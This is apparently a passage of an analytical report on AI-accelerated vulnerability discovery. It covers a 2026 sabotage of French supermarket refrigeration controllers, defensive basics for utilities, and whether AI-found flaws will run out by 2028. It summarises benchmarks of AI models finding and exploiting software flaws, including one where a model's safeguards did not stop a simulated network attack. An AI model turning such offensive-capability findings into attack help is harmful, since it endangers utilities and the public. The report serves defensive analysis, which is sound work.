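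Isolation gives the company more time to patch but also slows patching, because somebody has to check each update and carry it in.

### The refrigerators in 700 French shops

On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, attackers took over the refrigeration controllers of around 700 French food businesses. Most were supermarkets, but they also included butchers, a slaughterhouse and several food factories. Diario TI's *Francia culpa a Irán del sabotaje a la refrigeración de 700 supermercados* reports that the attackers started defrost cycles with no time limit, raised the defrosting temperature and switched off the temperature alarms. Some cabinets reached 50°C. At least 15 fires broke out, and the shops threw away food worth tens of millions of euros.

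Supermarkets, like utilities, run their refrigeration equipment for many years and rely on contractors to maintain it remotely. In the same campaign, the attackers hit Schneider Electric controllers at several small hydroelectric plants. French authorities called the effects there moderate and didn't say how many plants were involved, according to Révolution Énergétique's *Des petites centrales hydroélectriques françaises victimes de cyberattaques attribuées à l'Iran*.

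*Piratage des réfrigérateurs de supermarchés français* (2026) describes a scan for such controllers on 6 and 7 October by IPinfo, a company that collects data on internet addresses. In France, IPinfo found 1,331 control panels made by the Danish company Danfoss open to the internet, more than in the rest of the world combined. Only 195 had every available patch. Danfoss no longer supported another 527, and owners could have updated the remaining 600 or so but hadn't. Known flaws affected 85% of the panels in France and 84% of those abroad, so French shops were no worse at patching but had far more controllers online.

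Vincent Strubel, who heads the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, told the Senate that the attackers had found equipment directly on the internet with weak passwords and poorly protected controls. He said they had not used the flaws that the security firm Claroty published in August, which affected a newer Danfoss model and included one that bypassed the login. Danfoss said that most of the affected equipment was obsolete. Strubel is the better source on how the attackers got in, because his agency investigated the break-ins, while Danfoss was describing the age of its products.

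If Strubel is right, patching alone wouldn't have prevented the attack. Defrosting is a normal function of a refrigerator, so anyone who can log in can start it, even if the software is up to date. Taking the controllers off the internet would have stopped the attackers from reaching them this way. Laurence reports in *Cyberattaque des frigos* that ANSSI has advised since 2014 against exposing industrial systems, but can't impose this on supermarkets.

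The scan also suggests that isolation can be much faster than patching. Over the six months before the attack, the share of fully updated panels rose only from 14% to 24%. (The 24% evidently excludes unsupported panels, since 195 is only 15% of 1,331.) The attack gave owners a strong enough reason to disconnect their panels, and by 14 October, two days later, three quarters of the 1,331 had gone offline, leaving 316.

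Some owners may have put their controllers back into service without fixing the problem. France's computer emergency team warned that resetting a controller removes an intruder's changes but leaves the equipment as exposed as before, according to Menow's *Frigos piratés dans les supermarchés* (2026). The team told owners to remove public access before putting the equipment back into service.

### Who did it, and what the attribution covers

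On 9 November France formally blamed Shahid Kaveh, a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards also known as CyberAv3ngers. US authorities had linked the group to attacks on water facilities in 2023, in which it got into exposed controllers through default passwords. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Après le sabotage des systèmes frigorifiques, les infrastructures industrielles françaises* (2026) sets out the evidence: the attackers' servers had also been used to scout Schneider Electric equipment, a news channel linked to the unit publicised the attack on 13 October, and investigators found traces of Farsi.

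Traces of a language are weak evidence because anyone can plant them. The shared servers and the similarity to the unit's earlier operations are more convincing. Microsoft had also privately linked Iran to the attack at least two weeks before the announcement, according to three people quoted in The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*. Tehran rejects the accusation.

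The French finding covers only the October campaign. On the night of 1 to 2 November, somebody attacked refrigeration systems again, this time in at least 11 European countries. The victims included British meat suppliers and French blood service sites, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *France Attributes Supermarket Refrigeration Sabotage to Iran's IRGC* (2026). As of 9 November, nobody had officially attributed this second wave.

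Attacks on the same equipment with the same effects are not necessarily the work of the same people. An attacker can start by searching for a type of device and take whatever comes up, as Patel pointed out, so one badly protected model may attract both government hackers and opportunists in the same month. Libnanews' *Hybrid war in Europe* (2026) notes that pro-Russian groups have claimed similar attacks. The distinction hardly affects what a shop or utility should do, because taking the controller off the internet keeps out both kinds of attacker.

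As Strubel explained it, the attack did not require AI. It is strong evidence for Clinton's advice to isolate equipment and get the basics right, but it isn't evidence either way about whether AI-discovered flaws are overwhelming operators.

### How much do the basics help?

Xataka interprets the basics that Clinton wanted boards to fund as access control, a second login factor, recoverable backups and incident plans. The five agencies recommend several of the same measures but don't estimate how much each one reduces break-ins, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

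The best figures are for adding a second login factor. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), Lucas Meyer and colleagues at Microsoft studied business accounts with suspicious activity. They estimated that a second factor cut the risk of a takeover by 99.2%, and by 98.6% if the password had already leaked. Microsoft sells such logins, and the study covered its cloud accounts rather than systems that control pumps. Even if the true effect is somewhat smaller, few other security measures are nearly as effective.

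A second factor protects only the logins where someone has turned it on. The exploit that Google stopped in May would have bypassed it, and the attackers in the ConnectWise case used the stolen identities of applications, which can't confirm a login by phone. Many industrial controllers can't require a second factor, so a utility has to require it at the VPN or wherever else people enter the plant's network, as the agencies recommend.

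The French attack is the clearest evidence for access control, though it doesn't provide a percentage. In Verizon's study, 69% of breaches began with something other than a software flaw, such as a stolen password, and even instant patching would not stop those. Some measures, such as dividing the network, help against both kinds of breach.

Backups can shorten an outage, though they don't keep attackers out. After ransomware disabled the control system of a waterworks in Minot, North Dakota, staff read the gauges by hand for 16 hours while the systems were rebuilt, according to OKDiario's *Anthropic kept Mythos away from the public because it was too dangerous* (2026). The plant serves about 80,000 people. For such a recovery, a utility needs copies of the programs its controllers run as well as its office files. It may also need spare equipment if attackers corrupt the built-in software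 of industrial devices, as they did in Poland.

The value of an incident plan is the hardest to measure. The two waves of refrigerator attacks offer a rough comparison. In October, shops discovered in the morning that their food had spoiled. In November, staff at the French blood service quickly noticed the rising temperature and moved some of the blood to other cold stores, which prevented serious consequences. The blood service may have had better alarms or more people on duty at night, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the plan. The October attackers had switched off the alarms in the controllers they took over, which is a good reason for the water company to have a few gauges that work independently of the network and people who know how to run the pumps by hand.

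If the company's board can pay for only one thing this month, it should be finding every outside connection and closing those the plant doesn't need. Next, the board should have two-factor authentication added to the remaining logins. Backups and practice in running the plant manually are more important than the lack of statistics on them suggests, because at a waterworks the length of an outage can matter more than the break-in itself.

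### Anthropic's programme for utilities

Anthropic launched its Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which brings AI to utilities, two weeks before Clinton asked for help "not for ai". The programme is one of the two main parts of the company's Cyber Mission of 8 October, along with the scanning service for open-source projects. It offers defenders of operational technology Anthropic's models, on-site engineers and research on attackers. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, describes this as a step beyond giving defenders access to the models.

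Anthropic started with 11 partners, including CrowdStrike, Hitachi and the consultancy PwC. The plan is for suppliers and security firms to build Claude into the products and services that utilities already use. This makes sense for small utilities, because one supplier may maintain equipment for many of them. A supplier that closes its own insecure remote connections could protect all its customers at once.

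As with the April guide, the two messages conflict less than they seem to. An AI model can help a supplier find flaws, and perhaps help a utility list its equipment or check a firewall's rules, but it can't replace an old controller or visit a pumping station. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a description of such systems as "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

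If AI finds flaws in controllers faster than utilities can install the updates, it can endanger utilities as well as help them, because each published fix also helps attackers. A utility that isolates its controllers first can benefit from AI's search for flaws with much less risk.

Duke Energy and other large American power companies spent months asking for access to the strongest AI models and received it only towards the end of the summer. In November they were still testing the models and fitting them into their defences.

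Small utilities have a more basic problem, a shortage of staff. Commenting on the August notice in SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*, John Watters of the security firm iCounter described a utility where one IT person handles everything from email to the treatment plant's controllers. He called the agencies' advice good but wanted direct funding and shared tools, because most small utilities can't build their own security programme. Security firms gain from such spending, but his description is credible, and more advice won't fix the staff shortage.

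Anthropic has separately offered up to $15 million in credits to American state, local, tribal and territorial governments. Smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000 each, and those that oversee power, water or transport may get more, according to SC Media's *Anthropic launches $15 million cyber defense program for state and local governments*. At $100,000 each, the money would reach 150 governments, while the country has tens of thousands of water systems. The offer includes weekly training, but the credits pay for the use of Claude, not for firewalls, spare controllers or technicians.

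Many utilities will not have patched everything before the flood that Clinton predicted in August is due, and most small ones will not have an AI programme. They could still take their exposed controllers off the internet, as most of the French owners did within days. This would be harder for a water company with distant pumping stations than for a supermarket, because the company would have to set up a safe remote connection or send staff to the stations.

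## Will the danger ease after about 18 months?

Clinton expects AI to ease the danger it is now causing. In a later post on X, which Xataka summarises, Clinton said that much smaller and cheaper models will gain the hacking skills of today's strongest ones. In this forecast, which Clinton named "vulnzero", developers will routinely use such models while writing software, and security mistakes will stop reaching finished products.

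That is a reason for things to improve, but it doesn't explain why they should do so around April 2028. It also depends on four assumptions:

1. Small, cheap models become good enough at finding flaws.
2. Developers run them on nearly all new code, and the code gets cleaner as a result.
3. The flaws already present in older programs run out, or at least become rare.
4. The repaired software reaches the machines that people use.

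Attackers need only the first of these to come true.

### Can small models find the same flaws?

In April, the security company AISLE tested eight small or cheap models on the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview had found. All eight recognised it, as Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens, or pieces of text.

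But Fort had given the models the faulty function on its own and explained where its data came from, so they did not have to search the operating system for the flaw. They also did worse on the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, which depends on how the program compares very large numbers. Only one of the eight identified the whole problem, and another labelled the code "robust".

*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested three models with less help. For each of six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, the models received the right file but weren't told which part was wrong. Each model had three tries per flaw and could read the code but not run the program. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, Claude Opus in 1 and the Chinese model Kimi K2 in none. The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier it lists belongs to a version from May 2025,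 so the result is a poor guide to newer Claude models.

Both experiments tested Kimi K2. It found the FreeBSD flaw and rated it critical when given the faulty function itself, but missed it three times when given nearly 3,000 lines to read. The prompts and possibly the model versions also differed, but much of the difficulty evidently lies in knowing where to look.

A program can do part of that job by splitting the code into pieces and giving each one to a cheap model. AISLE's *System Over Model* describes such a program, which found the FreeBSD flaw repeatedly with models as small as the one above. For *System Over Model, Tested*, an outsider called clearbluejar ran it on about 50 files with two open-weight models. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first, and that result changed only after another run. APNIC's researcher had more success with a more elaborate system, finding new flaws with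 models that included the open-weight GLM 5.1. *Code-Augur* (2026), a paper about another such system, reports that the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro took two and a quarter hours and $1.39 to find a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that Mythos had reported first.

AISLE sells this kind of system, so it has an interest in concluding that the system matters more than the model. The evidence supports the more limited claim that cheap models can find many of these flaws once something else has narrowed the search. The models may also need many attempts, though this matters less when each one costs so little.

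Proving that a flaw is real is harder for them. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, tested twelve versions of Alibaba's Qwen models that each fit on a single graphics card. The models got the source code and a description of a known flaw, and had to write an input that crashed the program. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, succeeded in 14 of 30 runs, and the newest 27-billion-parameter model in 21.

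In almost every run the researchers examined, the model named the right function, even when it failed to produce a working input. Compressing a 27-billion-parameter model to about a quarter of its size did not visibly hurt its performance. It succeeded in 19 runs, compared with 18 before compression. Useful models may therefore soon run on fairly ordinary computers. However, the models tested were given a description of the flaw, which a developer checking new code would not have.

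### Attackers get the cheap models too

Semafor reports that Jack Clark called Mythos "not a special model". In April, he forecast that Chinese open-source models would match it by about October 2027. Eight months later, those models are close to Mythos Preview at some tasks and well behind at others.

They are closest at reproducing known flaws. In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which scored 84.5% on the CyberGym benchmark, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Mythos Preview had scored 83.1% in April. Z.ai had trained its model specifically on such tasks, so the score may overstate its ability. The company delayed releasing the model's files for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, then published the files under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

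Open-weight models have had less success with exploits. In July, British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, then the best open-weight model they had tested, on the 41 Chrome flaws in ExploitBench. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it did not gain full control in any of them, whereas the leading American models did in 20. Kimi K3 did complete a simulated attack on a company's network once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it. In October, the newer GLM-5.3 failed to adapt the PHP exploit in Hacktron's test.

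Two later comparisons put the Chinese models closer to the leading models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November test by the company A Security, which planted 14 flaws in each of several web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them in every run, more than any of the Google, xAI and OpenAI models tested. However, the models worked from a list of 100 leads, and the test did not include Mythos. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that a DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on simulated company networks built by the testing firm Vals, against 81% for OpenAI's restricted hacking model Daybreak. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol.

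*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in July, puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten through most of 2025. At that pace, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. The institute cautioned that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat a jump as large as Mythos Preview's. Clark's forecast now looks cautious for finding flaws and about right, or slightly cautious, for exploiting them.

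The best models have meanwhile improved. In December, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that two new OpenAI models had taken over a well-protected simulated network, where every attempt by the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. Organisations with access to such models can stay ahead of criminals who use free ones, but this does little to help a waterworks that has neither the models nor the staff.

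Good, cheap models should make things worse before they make them better, which is a problem for Clinton's forecast. An attacker can use such a model the day it comes out. A developer has to fit it into the team's work, check its reports and fix what it finds, and users then have to install the fixes. If these models arrive in early 2027, as Clinton predicted in June for open-weight models, developers and users will have a little over a year to do this by April 2028.

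Attempts to keep free models from helping attackers could also delay vulnzero. The Chinese company Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on Moonshot's own test from 90.5% to 81.0%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. The test measures both finding and exploiting flaws, and developers need a model that can find them. China has also proposed export controls that would restrict AI tools for finding vulnerabilities.

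### Will the old flaws run out?

In *AI models are propelling rapid growth and revealing vulnerabilities*, McLaughlin (2026) reports that government officials and security experts say AI is finding bugs that were always there rather than creating new ways to attack. If so, there is reason for hope, because each repair leaves one fewer bug. The security consultant Jake Williams expects more old bugs to surface but thinks there is "only so much of this low-hanging fruit", according to The Vanguard USA.

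Suppose a program contains N flaws, and people find and repair a share p of those that remain each month. After t months, N(1 − p)^t are left. For a program with 1,000 flaws, the formula gives these results:

| Share repaired each month | Left after 6 months | Left after 12 months | Left after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 886 | 785 | 695 |
| 5% | 735 | 540 | 397 |
| 10% | 531 | 282 | 150 |
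| 20% | 262 | 69 | 18 |

Eighteen months could therefore be ample or far too short, depending on a share that nobody knows. The formula also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. If instead half of the 1,000 flaws are easy, with 30% of them found each month, and half are hard, with 1% found, discoveries fall from 155 in the first month to 22 in the seventh. About 507 flaws are then left, although the program looks nearly clean, and a stronger model may make the hard ones easy to find.

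Something like this seems to have happened with Firefox. Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities, most of which Mozilla fixed in version 148, and Mythos Preview then helped find 271 for version 150. The idea that vulnerabilities are running out would be easier to believe if several searches with equally strong models had each found fewer than the one before.

Curl comes somewhat closer to that. Its October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, one of high severity, and Anthropic's November scan found only five, all of low severity. The searches differed, so this only hints that severe flaws are getting scarce in one heavily examined program. In PHP, by contrast, researchers had used AI to find critical flaws for a second time by late November, as Faisal notes.

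### Estimating what is left from overlap

If two searches keep finding the same flaws, there are probably few others. Biologists use this idea to estimate how many fish there are, by marking and releasing one catch and then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second. For software, the estimated total is the number of flaws found by the first search times the number found by the second, divided by the number found by both.

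Suppose one team finds 100 flaws, another finds 80, and 20 are on both lists. The estimated total is 100 × 80 ÷ 20, or 400 flaws. The teams have found 160 different ones, which leaves an estimated 240 undiscovered. If 40 flaws were on both lists instead, the teams would have found 140 different ones out of an estimated 200, leaving 60.

The calculation works only if the searches are independent and every flaw is equally likely to be found, and neither is true of AI searches. Two teams using similar models will tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, so the calculation will underestimate how many remain. The many duplicates in Anthropic's ledger can't be used for this calculation because they come from one company's searches.

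Real examples of two groups discovering the same flaw are easy to find but hard to interpret. VulnCheck describes an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. In October, according to a statement in Zvi's *The Hackening*, staff at Chainguard found the PHP flaw in one night with little more than a request to look for bad vulnerabilities. But they had just heard that something was coming in PHP, so their search was hardly independent.

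FreeBSD shows how little can be concluded from the available numbers. By AISLE's count, the project's security notices from late March and April credit three flaws to AISLE and three to Anthropic, with none in common. The simple formula fails here because it would divide by zero. A standard correction for small samples gives a total of 15, but a single shared flaw would have reduced that to seven. A notice may also name only the first finder, which would hide any overlap.

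### An old argument about depletion

Long before AI models could help find flaws, researchers argued about whether finding them leaves noticeably fewer to find. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla looked at how fast people had found flaws in several operating systems and could not rule out a constant rate. He argued that if finding flaws barely reduces the supply, publishing them may do more harm than good, because it alerts attackers while many users don't patch.

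In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied OpenBSD over seven and a half years. They found that people reported flaws in the oldest code less often over time, so the software was improving with age, but slowly. Half of the known flaws in that code took at least 2.6 years to find.

Later events give both sides some support. The OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found dates from 1998, so it was present for nearly all of the period Ozment and Schechter studied and for two decades afterwards. The falling rate of discovery showed that people were finding fewer flaws with the methods they had. AI may now deplete the supply of vulnerabilities much faster, but it has also shown that the supply was larger than earlier methods had revealed.

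The best new evidence comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), which compares large American companies in Project Glasswing with Chinese companies that had no access to Mythos Preview. The Glasswing companies more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed. The share that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from a starting level of 1.4%.

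In a second comparison, with other large non-Chinese companies, the number of exploited flaws did not change, so the fall in the exploited share does not necessarily mean that attackers are running out of flaws. If disclosures double while the number of exploited flaws stays the same, the exploited share halves. Attackers were apparently not using the extra flaws. Fixing them may well prevent future attacks, particularly once criminals have better models, but it had not visibly reduced current ones.

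Another of Mosk's results fits depletion better. After the launch, outside researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many elsewhere. The companies may already have removed the flaws a person could find, or the researchers may have moved on because they expected others to find the flaws first. Mosk counted disclosures and could not observe how many flaws remain.

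### Will new code really be cleaner?

Even a program that loses 10% of its flaws every month will never get close to zero if developers keep adding more. If the program with 1,000 flaws gains 50 new ones a month, it will still have about 575 after 18 months and will never fall below 500. If it gains only five a month, it will have about 193. This is why Vulnzero matters, even though it does nothing directly about the flaws that worry people now.

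OpenSSL, curl and the AI agent OpenClaw have started using AISLE's tool to check proposed code changes for vulnerabilities before accepting them. OpenClaw has hundreds of entries in the vulnerability register, but nobody has said how many of those flaws entered the code after the checks began.

False alarms could stop developers from using small models in this way. When Fort gave six models the repaired FreeBSD function three times each, only one correctly accepted it every time, and three reported a flaw in every run. Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes, ten of which contain a vulnerability. A checker that catches nine of them and wrongly flags a tenth of the harmless changes produces 108 warnings, 99 of them false. Most teams would soon ignore it. Requiring a working demonstration of each flaw would remove many false alarms, but García-Carrasco and colleagues' small models did worst at this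 step.

AI also writes much of the new code. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Hammond Pearce and colleagues had the programming assistant GitHub Copilot complete tasks in which security mistakes were likely. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote were vulnerable. Today's models write far better code, so that percentage is out of date, but the amount of code has grown too. If a company's AI makes half as many mistakes per line as its staff did but writes four times as much, the company produces twice as many flaws. A checker that catches 80% of those flaws would bring the number down to 40% of what the staff produced.

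Some fixes introduce new mistakes. Zuoning Yin and colleagues, in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), found that roughly 15 to 24% of the fixes they sampled from large operating systems were wrong. Most bad fixes don't open a security hole, but with so many patches going out in a hurry, even a small fraction that did would matter. Microsoft's November outage started with a faulty fix that had passed its tests.

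*Code-Augur* describes a different approach that might last longer. Its system writes down the rules a piece of code must obey, such as the largest input it can accept, and stores them with the program. Later changes can then be tested against the same rules, whether a person or an AI made the changes. This suits logic bugs particularly well, because the hard part of finding them is knowing what the program was meant to do.

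### Devices that nobody updates

A perfect version of a program released in 2028 won't protect a pump controller that still runs software from 2012. In *A year to fix security*, jyn makes the same point about power grids and argues that installing fixes is the hard part, because it can require a site visit or a carefully staged rollout to avoid downtime. A utility that replaces its controllers every 15 years will replace about a tenth of them in 18 months.

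Fixing new software can make old devices less safe for a while, because new and old versions of a product often share code and an attacker can study the fix to learn what is wrong with the old version. PHP's developers made an exception in October and repaired some versions they no longer supported, but many manufacturers of industrial equipment would not do the same, and some no longer exist.

For such devices, the danger will ease only if flaws become harder to reach or less useful. Resilient Cyber's *You don't need a frontier model to find zero days* recommends limiting which outside addresses a server can contact. An intruder then has trouble downloading tools or sending out stolen data. Like the isolation that Clinton wanted in August, this defence doesn't require knowing what the next flaw will be, and an organisation can adopt it well before 2028.

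### How other forecasts compare

Matthew Prince of Cloudflare made a similar forecast on the same day as Clinton. In Reuters' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*, Prince predicted a couple of years in which "every single week it's going to feel like the sky is falling". That would last until about October 2028. He said he already knew of several more severe flaws in critical software. This is a good reason to expect a bad winter, but it is weak evidence about the year after next. He too thinks that AI will eventually help defenders bring the problem under control. Cloudflare sells protection against such attacks, so a long crisis would be good for its business.

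Other forecasters have estimated when the worst will start. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, expected in April that actors hostile to the United States would have Mythos's abilities within a year or two. In Hyperdimensional's *New Sages Unrivalled*, he reasons that searching software thoroughly used to be expensive but gets cheaper every month. He accepts that defenders may gain in the end but expects models this strong to spread before people have repaired all critical software. According to Zvi, many participants at a small conference in October predicted a severely hostile internet within 6 to 12 months, a forecast presented without a calculation. Jyn argues in an essay that there is about a year to fix security because strong open-weight models are spreading faster than patches.

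These dates are compatible with Clinton's. Conditions could get much worse in 2027, when free models catch up, and begin to improve in 2028. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, doubts that they will get that bad. He told Reuters that the flaws AI finds tend to be exotic and hard for criminals to use. Attackers have exploited only a small share of flaws so far, which fits his view, but his argument is weaker for the future because models are also getting better at building exploits.

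April 2028 is a reasonable guess for browsers, phones and large cloud services, whose makers have the best AI models and can update their customers' software automatically. Small open-source projects could follow if somebody pays for checking and repairs. The date means little for waterworks, hospitals and shops with old equipment, because their risk depends mainly on what they disconnect or replace. Clinton's 18 months would be too short for most of them even if all new software were flawless from tomorrow.
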